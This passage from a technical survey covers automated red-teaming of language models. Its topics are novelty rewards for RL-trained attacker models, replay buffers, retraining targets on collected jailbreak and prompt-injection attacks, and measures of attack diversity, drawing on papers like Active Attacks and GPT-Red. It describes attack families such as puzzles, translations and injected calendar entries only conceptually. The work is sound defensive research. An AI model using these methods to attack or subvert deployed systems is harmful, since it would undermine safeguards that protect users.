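| Deduplicated (1,501) | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0 |
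| Last 500 attacks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Successes only, if all copies succeeded (250) | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes only, if all copies failed (150) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last two rows assume 150 other successes, each with a similarity of 0.2.

Deduplication weakens the 16-neighbour rule. The memory never holds more than one copy of ATTACK-5, so the attack keeps earning 0.47 however often the attacker writes it. A developer who deduplicates can compare each new attack with only the nearest stored one, or store a count with each entry, so that an entry with 100 copies fills all 16 neighbour places.

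If the memory holds only recent attacks, the attacker can earn novelty rewards by rotating through the same few methods. If it uses each of three methods for 500 attacks in turn, every return to an old method looks new because the memory no longer holds the earlier attacks. This may be useful when the target has changed in the meantime and the old method is worth trying again, but against a fixed target it rewards repetition.

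Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, compare new attacks only with successful ones. They calculate the similarity *x* only for attacks that succeed, and subtract a penalty based on

$$e^{kx}-1,\qquad k=\ln(11/6)$$

which is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1. (Their printed equations put a minus sign before the similarity, which taken literally would reward copying, but the text describes a penalty.) The small pool makes repeated successes expensive, as in the fourth row of the table. Repeated failures incur no penalty, so only their lack of success discourages them.

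### Showing the attacker its earlier attempts

In the methods above, the attacker never sees the memory. It has to infer from its rewards which attacks are no longer new. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI, put the earlier attempts in the attacker's input. The attacker makes several attempts at one goal. After each, it receives a message stating whether the attempt succeeded and, if necessary, that it was too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

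$$D(x_t)=1-\max_{s<t}\cos\big(\phi(x_s),\phi(x_t)\big)$$

This is the single-nearest rule, with a memory that starts empty for each goal. In training, the attacker makes five attempts, so the memory never holds more than four attacks.

Such a short memory can't stop the attacker from using the same five attacks for every goal. To vary attacks across goals, Beutel and colleagues first use a language model to produce thousands of different goals, each with an example attack and its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker's first attempt at each goal gets a higher reward if it is similar to the example. The examples rarely work, but they are varied, so this reward leads the attacker to try different attacks for different goals.

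As in deduplication, two attacks on the same topic can have similar embeddings even when their methods differ. Suppose an embedding has one component for topic and two for style, and that a word puzzle about the code word is (0.9, 0.44, 0) and a translation request for it is (0.9, 0, 0.44). Their similarity is 0.81, so the second attempt would have a novelty of only 0.19. Beutel and colleagues estimate the topic directions from the example attacks in the batch and subtract them from every embedding. This leaves (0, 0.44, 0) and (0, 0, 0.44), which have a similarity of 0, so the novelty rises to 1. The subtraction also removes any phrasing that the examples share, and with enough different examples in a batch, it would remove everything.

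The reward is the product of its parts, such as harm and novelty, rather than their sum. A failed attack with a harm score of 0 and a novelty score of 0.8 would therefore earn 0 instead of the 0.8 it would get from a sum.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Each figure below is an average over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained attackers, three training runs. Style variety is measured after subtracting the topic directions.

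| Method | Injection: style variety | Injection: success | Jailbreak: overall variety | Jailbreak: style variety | Jailbreak: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0.78 | 2% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Harm score only | – | – | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | – | – | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, single attempt | 0.56 | 32% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Several attempts, overall novelty | 0.50 | 42% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
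| Several attempts, style novelty | 0.62 | 35% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

For jailbreaks, rewarding novel styles raised style variety from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered success by about ten points. For prompt injection, the gain in style variety, from 0.56 to 0.62, is smaller than the variation between runs, and overall variety was 0.20 or 0.21 for all the trained attackers. Most of the variety in prompt injection seems to come from the varied goals.

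The curiosity-driven baseline is a weak point in the comparison. Its success rate varied by 42 points between runs. Hong and colleagues kept the whole history, but this baseline kept only the last ten batches, so an attack would have counted as new again after that, as in the example with ATTACK-5.

### A comparison on equal terms

Small differences in code can change the results of reinforcement learning, so Zheng and colleagues ran five methods on the same PPO code in their RedRFT benchmark. DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity-driven method. They attribute this to its limit on gibberish, whose weight the trainer adjusts during the run. But their version of DiveR-CT also used the nearest-neighbour term, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The original DiveR-CT stopped maximising harm at a threshold, but this version did not, so the threshold can't explain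 its better results.

CALM, another method in the benchmark, rewards unusual partial texts at every token instead of scoring the finished attack. It found harmful attacks faster than DiveR-CT, but its attacks were less varied. None of the five methods exceeded 0.5 on a combined score for harm and variety.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a new reward, the logarithm of the distance to the *k*-th nearest stored attack. It clearly beat DiveR-CT when the target continued movie reviews, but only matched it when the target followed instructions. The benchmark's variety score uses the same distance, so the score favours the new reward. All the attackers were GPT-2 models, and their attacks were at most ten tokens long, which leaves little room for different methods.

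Tan and colleagues worked with larger models. Over 16 rounds, their attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 22% to 68%. They trained the target and the judge alongside the attacker, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty penalty.

### Failures and remedies

The novelty reward changes as the memory grows, even if the attacker doesn't. Late in a run, most common phrases are already in the memory and the nearest neighbours are closer, so every attack earns a smaller novelty reward, and harm, whose weight is fixed, makes up more of the total reward. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO cancels only the part of this drop that all attacks in the group share.

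Beutel and colleagues rescale novelty within each batch. If the batch's novelty scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack with a raw novelty of 0.4 earns 0.92 when the batch mean is 0.3 but only 0.08 when it is 0.5. This keeps the reward on a steady scale, but an average attack always earns 0.5, even if the whole batch has become repetitive. Zheng and colleagues point out that novelty scores logged during training are unsuitable for evaluation for a related reason: each was calculated against a memory of a different size. They recalculate every score against the final memory.

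Fixed weights also work poorly when the target is hard to attack. Zhao and colleagues found that the curiosity-driven method's success rate fell sharply against two Llama models with safety training, while its attacks stayed varied. If almost nothing succeeds, novelty is the only reward the attacker can reliably get. DiveR-CT addresses this with an adjustable weight on harm.

A saved novelty score goes out of date as the memory fills, even if the target and the judge stay the same. ATTACK-5 earns 0.50 under the 16-neighbour rule when it is first written and nothing after 16 copies. If a replay buffer stores only a total reward of 1.4, with 0.9 for harm and 0.5 for novelty, each replay rewards the attacker for novelty the attack may no longer have. The trainer should instead store the harm score and the embedding, and recalculate novelty at each replay. It must exclude the attack's own entry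 from the comparison, or the single-nearest rule will always return zero. Even then, trajectory balance has no fixed distribution to learn, because the rewards that define the distribution change as the memory fills.

The attacker can also earn a novelty reward without finding a new method. Several of the curiosity-driven attacks in Zhao and colleagues' paper join words with hyphens into strings that no person would write. This lowers text overlap, but the underlying question is still of the same kind. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could add arbitrary text, so they cut the reward for long attacks by up to half. They also judged that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although they scored as varied on automatic measures. Limits on gibberish and length remove the crudest tricks, but they have the same biases as a fluency filter.

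Changing the topic is harder to prevent. In the jailbreak test, the success rates above count any harmful reply. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that met the assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. They attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying two judges at once, but the lower rate for attackers trained on several attempts could also arise if drifting from the goal is an easy way to differ from earlier attempts. Tan and colleagues add a reward only if a language model decides that the rewritten attack keeps the original goal. Subtracting topic directions instead reduces the reward for changing the topic.

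Finally, comparing a new attack with the memory takes longer as the memory grows. Embeddings are quick to compare on a graphics processor, but Zheng and colleagues found text overlap too slow to compute even in runs of 50,000 attacks, so they compare each new attack with a random sample of at most 768 stored ones. If the full memory contains ten copies of the new attack, the sample has a 14% chance of including one, so attacks repeated only a few times usually go unpenalized. A table of the highest count of each word sequence in any one stored attack would give nearly the same overlap score as a full search, without the sampling error. However, the developer would have to rebuild the table whenever entries left the memory.

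## Retraining the target on stored attacks and refreshing the store

Developers collect attacks to repair the target, and each repair makes part of the store out of date. In a full cycle, the developer exports a set of attacks from the log, pairs each one with the response the target should have given, adds harmless requests and retrains the target on the mixture. The stored scores still describe the old target, so the developer has to decide what to do with them before the attacker resumes.

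### Pairing attacks with good responses

The attack set is a view of the log containing confirmed successes, with near-duplicates removed and roughly equal numbers from each attack family. It excludes the goals and families reserved for testing. Each attack needs a response for the target to learn. Lee et al. and Yun et al. had the target write its own refusals. They gave it each attack with an added instruction to refuse, then trained it to give the same answer without the instruction. This needs no human writers and keeps the target's usual style. But some attacks may override the instruction, so a judge should check the refusals before training.

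Sometimes the best response to an attack is to resist it and still help the user. When the recipe assistant receives ATTACK-1, the word puzzle, it could keep its code word secret and offer a puzzle about another word. With prompt injection, a refusal usually fails the user, whose request was legitimate. If the user asks for tomorrow's meetings and a calendar entry contains INJECTION-1, the assistant should still list the meetings. In *GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues train targets by rewarding them for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

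The judge's mistakes are especially harmful at this step, because harmless requests in the attack set train the target to refuse such requests, which makes it less useful without making it safer. One of the example attacks that Yun and colleagues print is a harmless question about how doctors treat tetanus. Their judge, a version of Llama Guard, had placed it in a category for medical, legal and financial advice.

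### Adding harmless requests

Even with a clean attack set, the recipe assistant can learn to refuse all puzzles, because that rule fits the data perfectly if every puzzle in it is an attack. The developer therefore adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as a puzzle about an ingredient, a recipe to translate, or a calendar with an odd but innocent note. Each attack family needs its own harmless counterparts, because the assistant can't learn from ordinary conversation which puzzles are acceptable.

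Small increases in over-refusal matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and retraining raises the share of attacks that the target refuses from 40% to 95%. That stops 55 more attacks. If the share of harmless requests it refuses also rises from 2% to 5%, it refuses about 3,000 more harmless requests. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 55 attacks would have done.

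General benchmarks are a poor check for this problem because they do not test whether a target refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues each tested retrained targets on six such benchmarks, covering tasks such as science questions and arithmetic, and found little change.

OR-Bench, a collection of such requests, is more suitable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, used it to test three models after training them against their own attacks. The models refused 24% to 25% of the safe requests, compared with 28% to 30% under the next best defence. Without figures for the original models, it is unclear how much of this over-refusal came from the training.

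Repeating a small attack set many times may make over-refusal worse. Yun and colleagues retrain the target for 200 steps in batches of 1,024. With a set of 1,024 attacks, the target would see each one about 200 times.

### Training on every round or only the latest

Once the developer has attacks from several rounds, training only on the latest ones takes less time but can undo earlier repairs, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so learning to resist new attacks changes weights that helped it resist old ones. If the training data contain no old attacks, the loss does not penalize that change.

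Suppose the recipe assistant learns to resist puzzles in round 1 and translation requests in round 2. The invented success rates below show how forgetting might appear:

| Version of the assistant | Puzzles that succeed | Translation requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| After round 1 | 5% | 80% |
| After round 2, trained on translation only | 40% | 5% |
| After round 2, trained on both | 6% | 7% |

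A developer who tests only on the newest attacks would prefer the third version. But the attacker would soon return to puzzles, and if the developer trained only on those in the next round, the assistant might become vulnerable to translation requests again. The developer can detect this by testing each new version on attacks from every earlier round.

Training on all rounds takes more compute. With five rounds of 1,000 attacks, training on only the latest round each time uses 5,000 examples in total, while training on everything collected so far uses 15,000. A compromise that takes less compute is to train on the latest round plus a fixed-size sample of older attacks.

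Early rounds can also dominate the data, because more attacks succeed while the target is weaker. If three rounds produce 6,000, 2,000 and 500 attacks, the newest round makes up 6% of the total. Sampling equally from each round corrects this, but it repeats the newest attacks more often, including any that the judge mislabeled.

### Dealing with outdated rewards

Suppose the replay buffer holds 6,000 attacks that succeeded before the target was retrained, and 12% of them still work. Then 5,280 of the stored success labels are wrong. The errors can be very large in the reward Lee and colleagues use, which divides the average log harm score by β. If an attack's harm score falls from 0.9 to 0.01, its average log score falls by 4.5. At β = 0.1, the stored log reward is then 45 too high, and trajectory balance will push the attacker strongly towards an attack that no longer works.

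The developer has four main options:

| Option | Target calls | Effect on the 6,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the buffer | 0 | The attacker must rediscover the 720 that still work |
| Keep the old scores | 0 | 88% of draws from these entries reward an attack that now fails |
| Discount by age | 0 | All entries have less influence, whether or not they still work |
| Score again, five replies each | 30,000 | Scores become current, but the buffer still contains only known methods |

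Discounting stored attacks by age can't distinguish those that still work from those that don't. If each round halves the weight of old entries, the 720 good ones lose influence as fast as the 5,280 bad ones, and 88% of the remaining weight is still on wrong labels. Discounting works better when the target changes gradually, because an entry's age is then a better indicator of whether its score is still right.

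A small sample can help the developer choose. Trying each of 400 randomly chosen entries once gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{400}}\approx0.016$$

so the estimate will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate. If 90% still worked, keeping the old scores might be acceptable. At 12%, it is not. The sample gives the overall rate but doesn't identify the other working attacks. It can also hide differences between families. If nine in ten entries are puzzles, the sample will contain only about 40 attacks of other kinds, so the developer may need to sample each family separately.

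Scoring in two stages finds most of the working attacks with far fewer than 30,000 calls. Suppose the 720 still succeed on 80% of tries and the rest on 2%. One call for each entry produces about 576 successes from the first group and 106 from the second. Four more calls for each of these 682 bring the total to about 8,700 calls. This method misses the roughly 144 working attacks that fail on their first try.

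Stored attacks that failed before retraining also need rescoring, because retraining can open new weaknesses. Rescoring only the earlier successes would show which attacks the retraining fixed but miss earlier failures that now succeed.

The 5,280 attacks that no longer work should stay in the attack set, because they show the target what to keep resisting and help the developer detect forgetting.

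### Emptying the buffer in Active Attacks

In Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues, the attacker trains by trajectory balance for 5,000 updates. After every 1,000 updates, they retrain the target on all the successful attacks collected so far, return the attacker to its original weights and empty the replay buffer. Attacks that worked before now earn little reward, so the reset attacker has to look for different ones.

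Yun and colleagues also keep a separate global set of the successful attacks from every round. At the end, they train a fresh attacker to imitate this set, much like the second stage of Lee and colleagues' method, and use 1,024 of its attacks to retrain the target. Because the set covers all rounds, the order of the earlier updates doesn't bias the final target.

Active Attacks was tested on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table compares it with ordinary trajectory balance followed by the same imitation stage. The figures are *defence rates*, the share of attacks that fail to draw a harmful reply, averaged over the four targets and three runs.

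| Source of the test attacks | Original targets | Retrained with trajectory balance | Retrained with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker shown examples | 98.08% | 99.65% | 99.83% |
| Imitation of public attacks | 98.45% | 99.65% | 99.83% |
| REINFORCE | 7.85% | 93.39% | 100.00% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 18.48% | 83.56% | 99.28% |
| Trajectory balance | 3.45% | 97.89% | 99.76% |
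| Active Attacks | 11.25% | 71.86% | 99.56% |
| Average | 39.59% | 91.00% | 99.71% |

More than half of the gap between the averages of 99.71% and 91.00% comes from Active Attacks' own attacks, which resemble the ones that only its targets had trained on. Without the row for those attacks, the averages are 99.7% and 94.8%. The improvement against PPO's attacks is better evidence, because neither target had trained on them.

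The original targets resisted 11.25% of the attacks from Active Attacks but only 3.45% of those from trajectory balance. This may be because some attacks from later rounds exploit weaknesses that appeared only after retraining. Rescoring the global set against the original target would show how many of its attacks exploit such weaknesses.

Yun and colleagues also report a gain of more than 400 times in the "cross-attack success rate", from 0.07% to 31.28%. These figures compare two attackers on two different targets. Active Attacks had a 31.28% success rate against a target retrained on trajectory-balance attacks, while the trajectory-balance attacker had a 0.07% success rate against a target retrained with Active Attacks.

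That ratio, which is for the Qwen target, depends heavily on its tiny denominator. If each of the three runs tested 1,024 attacks, 0.07% is about two successes in total. The ratio is about 120 for Mistral and 40 for Gemma, and it is undefined for Llama because no trajectory-balance attack succeeded. The two rates are more informative than the ratio, although the 31.28% also varied widely between runs.

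Training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and retraining the target during the run added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%. The variety of the attacks increased with each round for about five rounds, then levelled off.

The final attack set, found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, also helped other models resist attacks. Yun and colleagues used it to retrain nine larger models. The defence rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 99.28%, compared with 70.51% after training on trajectory-balance attacks. The test attacks all came from attackers trained against the small Qwen model, so the larger models may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

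The October 2025 version of Active Attacks, including its appendix, does not test the effect of emptying the buffer separately or compare training on all rounds with training on only the latest. The method changes the target, the attacker and the buffer together, but resetting the attacker and emptying the buffer address different problems. An attacker that keeps its weights starts each round still tending to write attacks that now fail. A new attacker with an old buffer learns the same tendency from outdated rewards. Testing all four combinations of keeping or resetting the attacker and the buffer would separate the effects, and a fifth set of runs could keep the buffer but rescore its attacks.

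Some indirect evidence suggests that emptying the buffer isn't essential. Active Attacks also improved attackers trained with REINFORCE, which learns from fresh attacks and needs no replay buffer. In that case, the benefit must come from retraining the target, resetting the attacker, or both.

### Reusing a store for another target

Lee and colleagues rescored old attacks for a new model rather than a retrained one. They took the attacks stored while training an attacker against Gemma-2b-it and recalculated the harm scores for each of five other models. They then filtered the attacks by the new harm scores and the old fluency scores, and trained a new attacker to imitate those that passed. This attacker succeeded much more often against the new model than the attacker trained against Gemma did.

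The procedure, which they call re-ranking, skips the long first stage of training, but scoring all the attacks from a run again, with the same number of replies per attack, takes as many target calls as the original run. A developer can avoid many of these calls by applying the fluency filter first, since changing the target doesn't affect fluency.

Re-ranking would work the same way for a retrained version of the old target, but in both cases it can find only attacks that the earlier search stored. If the new target has a weakness that Gemma lacked, the old attacker had no incentive to explore it. The success rate after re-ranking therefore measures how much the two models' weaknesses overlap better than it measures how safe the new model is.

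### Replaying only failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* uses stored cases to train the attacker and the target at the same time. In its method, Safety Self-Play, one language model plays both roles, writing an attack for a harmful goal and then answering it. A judge scores the answer from 1 (a safe response) to 5 (full compliance). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the target's is (5 − score)/4, so they add up to 1.

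*Reflective experience replay* stores each role's failures separately. If the attacker's reward is below a threshold, its goal enters one pool, and if the defender's reward is too low, the attack enters another. To choose what to replay, the trainer gives item *i* the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is its latest reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the trainer has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the pool and *c* sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours bad failures, and the second favours items that have had few replays. This is an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, a standard way to balance known problems against uncertain ones.

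Suppose *N* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.5. An attack with a defender reward of 0 that the trainer has replayed nine times has a priority of 1.42. A new attack with a reward of 0.25 has a priority of 2.06, so the trainer replays the new attack first, although the defender's failure against it was less severe.

The method avoids outdated rewards because the pools supply only goals and attacks. At each replay, the current model writes a new attack for the goal or a new answer to the attack, and the judge scores the result and replaces the old score. Training needs no importance ratio because the model learns from its own current output. The old score still affects when the item is replayed, but the UCB term raises the priority of items that have had few replays.

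If the new reward reaches the threshold, the attack leaves the pool. This keeps the pool focused on unsolved cases, but one lucky answer can remove an attack that still works. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing on its first replay. The rule also removes the old attacks that protect against forgetting. If a later update undoes a repair, the attack returns to the pool only if the attacker finds it again. Requiring several good answers before removal and occasionally retesting removed attacks would reduce both problems.

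Versions of the system without replay, or with a different sampling rule, did worse on average. The table gives the mean success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, calculated from the published results:

| Model | No replay | Replay without UCB | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

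The version without UCB did slightly better than the full system in four of the 24 comparisons, although according to the paper the full system always had the lowest success rate. One of the full system's results for Vicuna is 5.1% in the main table but 10.1% in this comparison, so small differences deserve little weight. Replay seems to help, but the test doesn't show that it works by preventing forgetting, because replayed items are also extra training data. A fair comparison would give the version without replay the same number of additional new attacks.

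### Old attacks and old targets in GPT-Red

GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, mainly writes prompt injections. During training, it can test drafts on a target before submitting its final attack. The trainer discards the drafts and rewards the attacker if the final attack is valid and succeeds. Several targets train at the same time, so the attacker has to adapt as they improve. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as it had for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models.

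Wallace and colleagues do not describe a replay buffer for the attacker. They reuse old target models instead, training GPT-Red against past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, including those most resistant to attack. Keeping old targets is another way to deal with outdated rewards, because a score recorded against a model remains correct if the model's weights and settings stay fixed. It takes more compute than keeping old attacks, since the developer has to run every old model.

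Training against several targets also made the attacks more varied. In early experiments with one target, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Another attacker trained against nine fixed models. Attacks that succeeded on one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

Attackers can also forget, so Wallace and colleagues tested attackers saved at different points in a self-play run against targets saved throughout the same run. Later attackers almost always did better against all the targets, including early ones. An attacker trained against a fixed target was strong mainly against that target and more likely to collapse. This suggests that self-play helped the attacker keep its earlier skills, though the evidence comes from one type of task.

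Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other versions of GPT, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. They also built a test from attacks collected in past self-play runs and from older, untrained attackers.

A third use was to train GPT-5.6, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time. Wallace and colleagues measured the average success rate of each attack in a set from GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This makes the test harder than a random split would, but a strong test attack may still use the same method as a weak training attack. The researchers therefore also withheld whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one.

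GPT-Red also wrote new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 public competition, and fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from that competition, counting one verdict that a manual check corrected. Its defence rate against injected text that imitates a model's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI also measured over-refusal, but the paper gives no figures for it.

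The test against GPT-Red is also easier than it appears, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's output. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test.

### Turning episodes into rules

A developer can also repair a target without changing its weights. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, studied agents that bargain, bid and trade in simple economic games. The attacker is the other player, and its score is its profit. A search program rewrites the attacker's instructions, plays several games with each version and keeps the most profitable ones. The rules of the game determine the score, so this method needs no separate judge.

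In one game, two players divide 100 units, and each has a cost of 30. An equal split gives both a profit of 20. Before the search, the attacker's average profit against six models was between 20 and 22. Afterwards, it was between 39 and 65. To make 65, the attacker takes 95 units and leaves the target with 5, a loss of 25 after costs that the target could have avoided by rejecting the offer.

*Profit is the Red Team* then turns the episodes the target lost into short rules for the target's prompt. For the recipe assistant, a similar rule might be to keep the code word secret in every language, spelling and puzzle. One rule can cover many stored attacks, and a developer can read, test and remove it. Adding a rule leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't cause forgetting the way retraining can. But a long list of rules may contain contradictions, and an overly broad rule, such as refusing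 all puzzles, causes over-refusal.

With the rules in place, most of the previously successful attacks failed, and the target's profits rose substantially. That result covers only attacks the rules were written to stop, and a new search against the target with its rules could still find others. The system prompt is part of the target's version, so adding a rule also makes stored scores outdated, and they need the same checks as after retraining.

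## Checking whether the store has narrowed the attacks

If a retrained target blocks every stored attack, its faults may be gone, or the store may hold too few kinds of attack to reveal the faults that remain. To tell which, a developer has to measure how varied the attacks are and find where they lost variety. The attacker may have stopped writing some kinds of attack, a filter may have rejected them, or the sampling rule may rarely pick them.

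### Finding where variety was lost

The developer compares attacks from the untrained attacker, the current attacker, the whole log and the batches that the trainer replayed. Measuring the replay buffer as well helps to separate the effects of filtering from those of sampling. The invented figures below give the effective number of attack families (roughly how many are in regular use) for three runs with different faults.

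| Source of the attacks | Attacker has narrowed | Filter is too strict | Sampling is skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Current attacker | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Whole log | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Replay buffer | 4.4 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Replayed batches | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

If the current attacker's attacks are less varied than the untrained attacker's, the policy has narrowed. Much of this loss doesn't show up in the log, because the log still holds the varied attacks from early in the run. A drop in variety from the log to the buffer probably comes from the filters, deduplication or the eviction rule, and a drop from the buffer to the batches probably comes from the sampling rule.

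For a fair comparison, each sample should contain the same number of attacks on the same goals, and both attackers should use the same sampling settings. An attack that the trainer drew ten times counts ten times in the replayed batches, adjusted for any correction weights.

These faults also spread, because an attacker that trains on narrow batches will probably start to write narrower attacks, and eventually all the later figures will be low. Repeating the comparison during the run shows which figure fell first. That suggests a cause, but only a controlled test can confirm it.

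### Four measures and how they mislead

*Mean pairwise embedding distance* is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of attacks. With φ for the embedding and *n* for the number of attacks, it is

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

The *number of clusters* is how many groups remain after a program merges attacks whose similarity exceeds a stated threshold. The two measures can rank the same batches in opposite orders.

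Suppose batch A for the recipe assistant contains 50 copies each of a word puzzle and a translation request, which have a similarity of 0.1. Batch B contains ten copies each of ten attacks from different families, and any two different attacks have a similarity of 0.6.

| Measure | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
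| Clusters at a threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Harm categories | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of families | 2 | 10 |

Batch A scores higher on mean distance because its two attacks are far apart, even though it contains only two methods. Batch B has more clusters at a threshold of 0.7, but lowering the threshold to 0.5 merges all ten of its attacks into one cluster.

Cluster counts and average distance can also rank real attackers differently. When Kwon and colleagues counted clusters of successful attacks at a threshold of 0.7, their own attacker came first of five, with 134 clusters. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that they did not train, had 75. By average distance, their attacker came fourth, with 0.48 compared with 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1.

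The number of clusters also depends on the clustering method. In a separate comparison, 79 successful attacks from Jailbreak-R1 formed 78 clusters under greedy clustering but only 8 under HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. The count for Kwon and colleagues' attacker fell only from 107 to 81. Their attacker ranked first under both methods, but its lead over Jailbreak-R1 grew from about 1.4 times as many clusters to 10 times as many.

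Cluster counts also depend on how many attacks succeed. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes could form at most 79 clusters, whereas the other attacker had 976 successes. The raw count measures how many different successes an attacker finds in 1,024 attempts. To compare the variety of the successes, a developer would draw 79 successes at random from each attacker. An error in the number of successes would distort either comparison, and the published figures for Rainbow Teaming conflict. Its success rate is 66% in the main results, but the clustering comparison lists 38 successes, which would be under 4% of 1,024 attacks.

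*Category coverage* is the number of harm categories in which an attacker has at least one success. Yun and colleagues used it because they had found embedding distance misleading. Attackers trained with PPO and a novelty reward, or with trajectory balance, wrote attacks that were fairly far apart in embedding space. Yet in the examples printed for one target, the PPO attacker's attacks all concern non-violent crimes, and the trajectory-balance attacker's all concern privacy. Those from their own method, Active Attacks, cover six of the judge's 11 categories.

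They therefore propose a *categorical distance*. The judge assigns each attack to one of the 11 categories or to a twelfth for harmless attacks. Two attacks have a distance of 0 if their categories match and 1 if they differ. In a large sample, the average distance is

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks in category *k*. Unlike a simple count, this measure gives little credit for a single attack in a new category. But an attacker that writes half privacy attacks and half harmless questions scores 0.5, the same as one that divides its attacks equally between privacy and hate. Including only confirmed successes avoids this problem.

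Harm categories describe what an attack asks for, but not its method. An attacker that used the same story for all 11 categories would score 0.91. Every attack on the recipe assistant's code word falls in one category, whatever its method. Coverage also depends on the judge's labels. Kwon and colleagues found no attacks in the category for sex-related crimes from any attacker they tested, and they suspect that the judge had labelled such attacks as violent crimes.

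The *effective number of families* is $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is now the share of attacks in family *k*. It equals $K_{\text{eff}}$ in Kazdan and colleagues' formula if each family counts as one meaning. This measure comes closest to counting the attacker's methods, but it depends on how the attacks are labeled. Splitting puzzles into three subtypes raises the number even if the attacks stay the same, and the measure cannot detect an attacker that keeps repeating one puzzle.

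### Narrowing without replay

Tava tracked the variety of attacks during three training runs. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the target once, so the attacker received 24 updates per run.

After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals that it had not trained on. Tava measured success against the original target, so that repairs to the target would not hide the attacker's progress. With $d_b$ for the mean pairwise distance among the attacks on goal *b*, *attack diversity retention* is

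$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}$$

An ADR of 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original variety. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed only if the ADR and its 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and first-attempt success had risen by at least ten percentage points. The run also had to pass other checks, including ones for invalid attacks and over-refusal.

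| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | 95% interval, round 12 | First-attempt success, untrained to round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.70 | 4% to 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.54–0.68 | 0% to 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.70 | 0% to 77% |

All three runs met the criterion at round 12 and none did earlier, although run 1 missed it at round 8 by only 0.004.

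The decline was uneven. ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second in run 2, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied. Run 1 also recovered from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18 before it fell again.

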